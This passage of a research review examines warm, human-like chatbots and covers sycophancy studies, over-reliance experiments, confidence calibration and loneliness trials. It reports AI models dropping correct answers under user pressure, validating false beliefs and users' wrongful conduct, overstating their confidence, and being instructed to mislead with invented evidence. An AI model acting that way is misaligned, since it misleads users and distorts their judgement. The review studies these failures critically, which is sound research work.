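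People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.030). The odds of agreeing roughly doubled, so someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the plain chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one.

The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones (0.66 compared with 0.72 on the scale the analysis used). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but it just missed significance for right answers (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to accept whatever the chatbot said. That would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance, as in the invented example of the plain and warm styles in the section on terms.

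In this experiment, warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. With four options, a person can switch from one wrong answer to the chatbot's wrong answer, which increases agreement with the chatbot without reducing accuracy. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate drop in accuracy.

People's existing trust in chatbots mattered more clearly. Those with higher trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Their trust was a general attitude and did not adjust to each answer. However, Yazan and colleagues measured it after the task, so the task may have influenced it.

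### Wrong advice over several conversations

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser after using it repeatedly. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to invent evidence. It was right about the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant.

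The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

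In the first two experiments, participants were unsure about the fifth question, and the AI answered it correctly about half the time. The third experiment was a stricter test because participants had answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Each figure from that experiment is therefore an over-reliance rate.

People relied heavily on the AI from the first question, rather than slowly coming to trust it. When they learned the right answer after each question, they relied much less on an AI that had misled them. Without this feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it.

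People could still often judge a single claim on a subject they felt sure about, but they didn't conclude that the AI was unreliable. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they accepted 81% of the AI's true answers and 48% of its false ones during the first four questions, where it had disagreed with them. In the second experiment, people who had dealt with a consistently wrong AI said that it made more mistakes, but they followed it just as often.

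In the third experiment, 42% of people gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint that only stated an answer. But the conversations also contained arguments, which may explain the difference better than the conversational format does. A fairer comparison would put the same arguments in a written note. The format may matter too. In 2024 research cited by Yazan and colleagues, people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting its errors, when they got it from a conversation instead of static text.

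The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Across all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Past accuracy also made much more difference for the AI. On the last question, people accepted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

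The AI was more persuasive than the human advisers, which suggests that being human-like isn't what makes an adviser persuasive. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI guessed correctly. The AI had more knowledge of the subjects and wrote messages about four times as long. The human advisers were ordinary people who often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so the result doesn't show that people trust an AI more than a human expert.

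Jones and colleagues asked the AI to mislead people as effectively as it could, so an honestly mistaken assistant might be easier to resist. But their participants had been warned that the adviser might be wrong.

### What the experiments measured

| Study | What varied | What it measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-like design and sociability | Trust, in money and ratings | None overall |
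| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence and empathy | Trust, in ratings | Small for warmth, large for competence |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Warmth and personal references | Trust and reliance | None detected on either |
| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | Warmth | Over-reliance and under-reliance | More wrong answers accepted, and perhaps more right ones |
| Jones and colleagues | Record, feedback, and conversation or hint | Over-reliance and calibration | Calibration only with feedback |

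Only the last two studies included wrong answers, and only the experiment with six factual questions tested whether a warmer manner makes people accept them. The evidence that warmth causes over-reliance therefore depends heavily on one result with a p-value of 0.030, from 199 people answering questions that didn't affect their lives.

All five studies used text, and none combined wrong advice with a human-like voice. Jones and colleagues studied repeated use, but only over five short conversations in one sitting. A person who has confided in the same chatbot for a year might be slower to doubt it, or might have learned what it tends to get wrong.

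There is a little evidence on financial advice. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. This result is closer to the feared over-trust than anything in the table. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) examined which judgements about AI financial advice, such as whether it acknowledged risks, were associated with trust and with the intention to rely on it. Higher stakes did not detectably change these associations. Intentions are weak evidence of actual reliance, since people may be more careful when they are about to move their savings.

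### Confident wording

Sounding certain is different from sounding friendly, and a speaker can do either without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "expert mimicry", in which a language model uses citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing as an expert would, even when it has made something up.

An AI's stated certainty can affect how confident people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were about a quarter of a point more confident, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI's advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points. These figures measure people's confidence, not whether they followed the advice.

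An AI's certainty is often a poor guide to its accuracy, and so a poor reason for users to feel surer of its answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The models gave ratings of 80 or more to 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 to only 9%. OpenAI's model had an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model had confidence close to its actual accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, but was slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material. A user who learns how to interpret one chatbot's confidence could therefore misjudge another's.

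People also infer confidence from features that have little to do with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, compared several kinds of explanation and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

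Speed is another such feature. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked people to watch humans or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each decision-maker was. They judged faster answers to be more confident, even when this was unjustified.

This could partly explain why human-like design did not increase trust in the six-country experiment. The human-like chatbot varied its reply speed to imitate a person, while the machine-like one always answered fast. If quick answers seem more confident, the machine-like chatbot may have gained some trust from its speed, and the human-like one some from its name and informal tone. The researchers changed all these features together, so their results can't show whether the effects cancelled out. If they did, "human-like" is too broad a description to predict how much people will trust a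 chatbot.

### What people check

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People with more trust in chatbots were less likely to check. People were not significantly more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and its warmth made no significant difference either.

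Opening more web pages didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers had chosen each wrong answer because it was a common mistake in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm it. For example, many pages name elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, although the study of dolphins came earlier. People who consulted other AI sources did better overall. But they did no better on questions where they consulted more of them than usual, so people who check other AI sources may just be more accurate in general.

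Records of everyday conversations show similar variation. Biswas and Lin divided the replies that questioned an answer into requests for support ("What is your source?") and objections ("The notice says Monday"). Both were more common when the answer mentioned research or experts. They were also slightly more common when it expressed uncertainty, by about 10% for requests and 4% for objections, relative to accepting the answer. The subject and purpose of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the answer's wording did, but neither predicted them well.

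Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. These conversations made up 14% of those about technical help and 12% of those seeking information, but only 5% of those about writing.

Feedback may explain part of this. Someone who asks for help with a computer program can run it and see at once whether it works, much as Jones and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after each question. Some of the objections in the records may therefore come from people who tried the advice and found it didn't work. The tenant gets no such feedback until after she sends her letter.

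## Do warm and agreeable systems give worse answers?

Yazan and colleagues tested warmth by giving people the same answers in a plain or a warm style. But when a company trains a model to be warmer, the model's answers may change too. If they become less reliable, people could over-trust the model even if they trust it no more than before.

Suppose someone accepts 90% of a chatbot's answers, and its errors rise from 10 to 17 in every 100 answers. They now accept about 15 wrong answers instead of 9. Their over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, is still 90%, so measuring only that rate would miss the increase.

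### How human ratings can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good replies. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between replies, often in these steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
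2. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the kind of reply people pick.
3. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing comparisons, which found that replies were more likely to win if they matched the user's views.

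Training can also amplify a small preference. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing reply's score is higher by the logarithm of those odds, about 0.41. Training that fully optimises the score then multiplies the chatbot's own odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1, because 1.5^10 is about 58. Real training usually stops short of this optimum.

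*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically. Roughly, the model becomes more likely to agree if agreeing replies score higher on average than the others among the replies it already tends to give.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for this kind of behaviour in April 2025. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had begun "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal. Users can click thumbs-up as soon as they read a reply, before they find out whether the advice was good.

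But most sycophancy may not come from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table averages the results over the three models.

| Sycophancy test | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
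| Sides with the user's stated opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates or avoids challenging someone who asks for advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model's largest increase on the opinion test (11.7 points) came in a later training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of human approval.

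This doesn't rule out human ratings as a partial cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have copied a habit that the larger ones learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues also found that in the preference data for all three models, the preferred replies were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. They measured this using a pattern of internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy.

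### Models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made models warmer without using ratings. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, making the style warmer but keeping the facts the same. The instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), asked for caring language, reassurance, an informal style and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen on the rewritten replies.

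They asked the original and warm models 500 questions on each of three subjects (trivia, common falsehoods and medicine) and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In some versions the user also mentioned a feeling, said something about their relationship with the chatbot, or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the unmodified questions wrong, depending on the subject. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

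| Questions | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four subjects, nothing added | 7.4 |
| User says they are sad | 11.9 |
| User admires or defers to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages. That range presumably describes particular models and conditions. Even a 7-point rise is large for a change meant to affect only style.

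Sadness made the gap wider, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. This is worrying because people who turn to a warm chatbot for comfort are often sad. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives the example in its 2026 summary of the study of a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

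The warm models had not simply become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This suggests that retraining on these conversations was not enough by itself to raise the warm models' error rates.

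### Is warmth to blame, or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and added a control missing from the earlier study, in which models were trained on ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained models, in percentage points.

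| Model | Replies used for training | Common falsehoods | Trivia | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen | Original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | Original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

The original replies harmed performance about as much as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

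This objection is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. All three models had about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the cold control used much larger models. Small models may lose knowledge more easily when developers retrain them, as the smallest Llama did in the first study. The larger training set may also have done more damage, regardless of its tone.

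The rebuttal is even weaker on sycophancy. Before any retraining, the three models sided with the user in 94% to 96% of cases on its sycophancy test, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate. Shi and colleagues also didn't use emotional messages to test the models trained on original replies, although Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest effects with such messages.

The cold control also has limits. Cold training improved one of the models, so some of the gap between warm and cold may reflect a benefit of directness. The warm rewrites validated people's feelings, so the models may have learned to validate users' beliefs too. To settle this, researchers would need to train the same large models on original, warm and cold replies, then test them all with sad users who state false beliefs.

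### Agreement about people's own conduct

Trivia has right answers, but people also ask chatbots whether they have behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 points higher on average.
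- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had said yes, the models approved in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or otherwise problematic acts, the models approved in 47%.

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This figure seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps, because the Reddit community's rate was 0% and a relative increase over 0% is undefined.

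The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The top human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The rates for everyday advice and problematic acts count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, just 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice did either. The tests are also old. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, they ran between March and August of that year, on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

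Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

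After discussing a real conflict, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes: 1.5 to 2 points for feeling in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

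People trusted the agreeable chatbot more, rating it 6–8% higher for capability and 6–9% higher for integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the imagined disputes, the agreeable reply contradicted the community's verdict, so people put more trust in the chatbot that gave worse advice.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot only with a critical one, so it is unclear whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it. They left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot would have been the one that misled them.

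In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers also varied the tone of the reply. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply agreed with them affected both. Whether a chatbot ever disagrees with people is therefore a better guide to whether it will distort their judgement of a quarrel than how friendly it sounds.

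### Current models under pressure

Many sycophancy tests use a single question, but users often press a chatbot until it agrees. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. One language model played the user, responding to the chatbot's replies, and another judged the transcript. In the paper's running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot says there is no proof of intent, and the user answers, "I need you to take my side". A chatbot that then calls the delay deliberate fails the test, because the user has given it no new evidence.

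The judge scored sycophancy and coldness separately. A response counted as cold if it failed to acknowledge what the user had shared, represent it accurately or respect the user's choices. Each percentage below is the share of relevant scenarios in which a model failed.

| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, told to put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
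| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, told to put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6, ordinary | 26.2% | 26.4% |

Gemini had the highest sycophancy rate under ordinary instructions and Grok the lowest. The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence, which happened in a third of the sycophancy scenarios on average. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

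These rates don't measure how often models flatter people in everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also made two versions of each and, where possible, kept one on which a DeepSeek model had failed.

### Can developers train warmth and accuracy separately?

Instructions to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic but also colder, which suggests a trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for firmness about facts and warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. On the four models they tested, these cut sycophancy by roughly half or more without making the models colder. Gemini's sycophancy fell to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's to 8.2%. The accuracy-first instructions reduced sycophancy more, and the researchers had tuned the combined instructions to their own scoring rules, so the gain might be smaller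 elsewhere.

GPT-6 Astra's ordinary results may be better evidence that warmth and resistance to pressure can go together. It resisted pressure about as well as Grok but was cold in only 0.9% of cases, compared with Grok's 26.4%. The models differ in too many ways to say which part of their training made the difference, but a model evidently doesn't have to be cold to resist pressure as well as Grok does.

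Users may not need much agreement to find a chatbot warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated critical to extremely flattering replies to personal and work conflicts. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but beyond a certain point, more validation mostly didn't make replies seem warmer. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again.

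Models tend to be more sycophantic when they play more agreeable characters. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models playing characters with different personalities and found this pattern in nine of them. However, playing a character often made a model less sycophantic than it was without one.

Shi and colleagues made two versions of a smaller training set, with 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. One version was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm where the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Even training on the uniformly warm version lowered accuracy by no more than 3 points on common falsehoods, trivia or medicine. But training on questions similar to those in the tests may have offset some of the harm from warmth.

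The results were less reassuring on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise indicates is true. Uniformly warm training lowered all three models' scores, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With tone matched to the task, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. A warm model can therefore keep its knowledge but become less likely to state it when a user wants a different answer.

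## Does human-like AI help or harm wellbeing over time?

A chatbot can affect people's wellbeing even if everything it tells them is true. It may comfort someone who has nobody else to talk to, or take up evenings that another person would have spent with friends. Experiments that last minutes or days mostly find that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. Trials that last weeks find little or no benefit, and studies over several months find some signs of harm. But the longest studies have the weakest designs, because researchers can't control for a year who uses a chatbot.

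### What a single survey can show

Much of the concern about companion chatbots comes from surveys. *The Rise of AI Companions*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), surveyed more than a thousand users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Users picked their main reason for using it, such as productivity, entertainment or companionship. People who used it for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively, told it a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

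That pattern doesn't show that the chatbots did any harm. In this invented example, a survey of 1,000 people gives the following result:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 150 | 100 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 150 | 600 | 20% |

Users are three times as likely to be lonely. Each of these stories would produce exactly those numbers:

- The chatbot has no effect. 300 people were lonely from the start, and half of them took up the chatbot, along with 100 of the other 700.
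- The chatbot makes people lonely. Only 200 people were lonely at first. A typical mix of 250 people took it up (50 lonely, 200 not), and 100 of those 200 became lonely.
- The chatbot helps. 400 people were lonely at first. 250 of them took it up, nobody else did, and 100 of the 250 stopped being lonely.

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, rather than chatbots making people lonely, a possibility researchers call reverse causation. It is a serious possibility for Character.AI, because people with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship.

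Surveying the same 1,000 people before any of them had a chatbot would distinguish between these explanations, because it would show whether the number of lonely people had stayed at 300, risen from 200 or fallen from 400.

Some surveys find the opposite correlation. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with fewer human ties. Among these users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which users of AI companions reported better wellbeing, most clearly if they were very lonely. Like the Character.AI survey, these surveys can't establish cause and effect.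 For example, an older person may use a chatbot because a grandchild who visits often set it up, and may be less lonely because of the visits.

### Relief within minutes or days

Experiments avoid reverse causation by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session in which they talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. It also helped more than people had expected. The later version in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) reports the same main result.

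The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human partner in the experiment was a stranger. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot comforts people as well as a friend would. People who answer the same question before and after a chat may also guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues checked for this in another experiment by asking about loneliness only after the chat, and the companion still helped.

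In a seven-day study, using an AI companion consistently reduced loneliness throughout the week, so the benefit didn't depend on the novelty of a first conversation. But daily relief doesn't necessarily make people less lonely over time, because someone can feel better after every chat and be just as lonely again the next morning.

To find out why the companion helped, the researchers compared it with an AI assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The benefit depended partly on how well the chatbot held a conversation, but more on whether people felt heard, meaning that they felt understood and treated with attention, empathy and respect. This supports the view that a warm manner does some good. The evidence about feeling heard is weaker than the evidence about the chatbots, because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but could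 not randomly assign whether they felt heard. People whose mood had improved for some other reason might have been more likely to say they felt heard.

### Two or three weeks with a chatbot

Longer trials have tested different things. The table shows what chance decided in five of them.

| Participants | Length | What chance decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 296 first-year students | 2 weeks | Supportive chatbot, human peer or journal | Only the human peer reduced loneliness |
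| 183 people | 3 weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships |
| 981 ChatGPT users (MIT and OpenAI) | 4 weeks | Text or voice, and the topic | Small differences between versions |
| 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | How strongly the AI sought a relationship | More attachment, no discernible benefit |
| 625 ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | One day or 14 days without AI | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

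UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned each first-year student to one daily activity. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely.

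Students reported less negative feeling after a chat with Sam than after writing in the journal, but at the end of the trial they were no less lonely than the journal group. This may explain why the trial seems to contradict the shorter experiments. A better mood will affect how someone answers a question about how lonely they feel right now, while their answers to a questionnaire about companionship and being left out depend more on the state of their friendships.

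Li suggests the chatbot failed because students had no chance to give anything back. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that people care less about what happens to a machine than what happens to a person.

The trial may show the value of a possible new friend more than the limits of artificial sympathy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the human pairs had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and students who live on the same campus can keep meeting in person. The paper also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li and colleagues say that their results don't show that chatbots are harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some older adults, might benefit.

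In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using a chatbot or playing word games. Compared with the word games, the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit or harm.

Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social connection tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends. But the study didn't randomly assign how much people anthropomorphised the chatbot. Someone who thinks of it as a friend may simply be more willing to say that it affected those relationships.

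Before-and-after studies often look more favourable than trials. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* followed new users of Luda Lee, a social chatbot, for four weeks. Loneliness had fallen after two weeks and social anxiety after four. Without a similar group of non-users, it is hard to know how much Luda Lee contributed. If people take up a chatbot when they feel unusually bad, many would feel better a month later anyway.

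### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start. However, they all used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare versions of it but can't show how lonely people would have been without it. Voice initially seemed better than text for loneliness and emotional dependence. Personal conversations led to more loneliness than open-ended ones but tended to produce less emotional dependence. All these effects were small.

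The result that attracted the most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less with other people. Participants chose how much time to spend, so this result can't show that the extra time caused the harm. Suppose a participant's flatmate moves out in the second week. The participant now has more empty evenings, so she talks to ChatGPT more, and she is also lonelier. The records would show heavy use followed by loneliness even if ChatGPT had made no difference or had helped a little.

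The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later changes, such as the flatmate leaving after the first questionnaire. Their finding that voice lost its advantage among heavy users has the same weakness, because they didn't assign anyone to be a heavy user.

Use was also light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion.

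*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which reports on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design, concludes that emotional support from AI was better only when people had chosen it, but that it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. If so, trials that assign people to a chatbot may underestimate how much it helps those who would have sought one out. Such trials may still show correctly what happens when a company adds a friendly assistant to a product that people use for something else.

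### Making the AI more or less human-like

Most of these trials compare a chatbot with some other activity, so they can't show whether its human-like manner makes a difference. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this manner directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern of internal activity that made a Llama model seek a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, talked about themselves and showed an interest in the user.

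In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the cold ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the cold ones.

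Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people who used relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. The sadness grew over the four weeks, while the feeling of being understood declined. Relationship-seeking AI also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also seen in gambling and drug use, but they stress that severe dependence is rare.

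The comparison with addiction overstates the results, since the rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The study found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks, but that is not the same as finding harm. Still, the trial counts against the idea that a warmer chatbot is better for people over time, because the extra warmth produced some early enjoyment and some lasting attachment without making people better off on these measures.

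Kirk and colleagues' findings also support the worry about companies' incentives. Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot were both the most appealing and the most likely to produce attachment, so a company that adjusted its chatbot to please people in first conversations would end up near the level that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking.

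### Two weeks without AI

Unlike these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomised whether existing users kept using AI. The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give it up, randomly assigning each person to stop for 14 days or for one day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants, so people couldn't just switch to another one.

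People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect. The average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). Their mood, wider wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly.

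According to the paper's summary, time spent socialising increased significantly. The detailed results are less clear. The average difference between the groups over the two weeks was not significant (p = 0.077), but the gap grew over that time.

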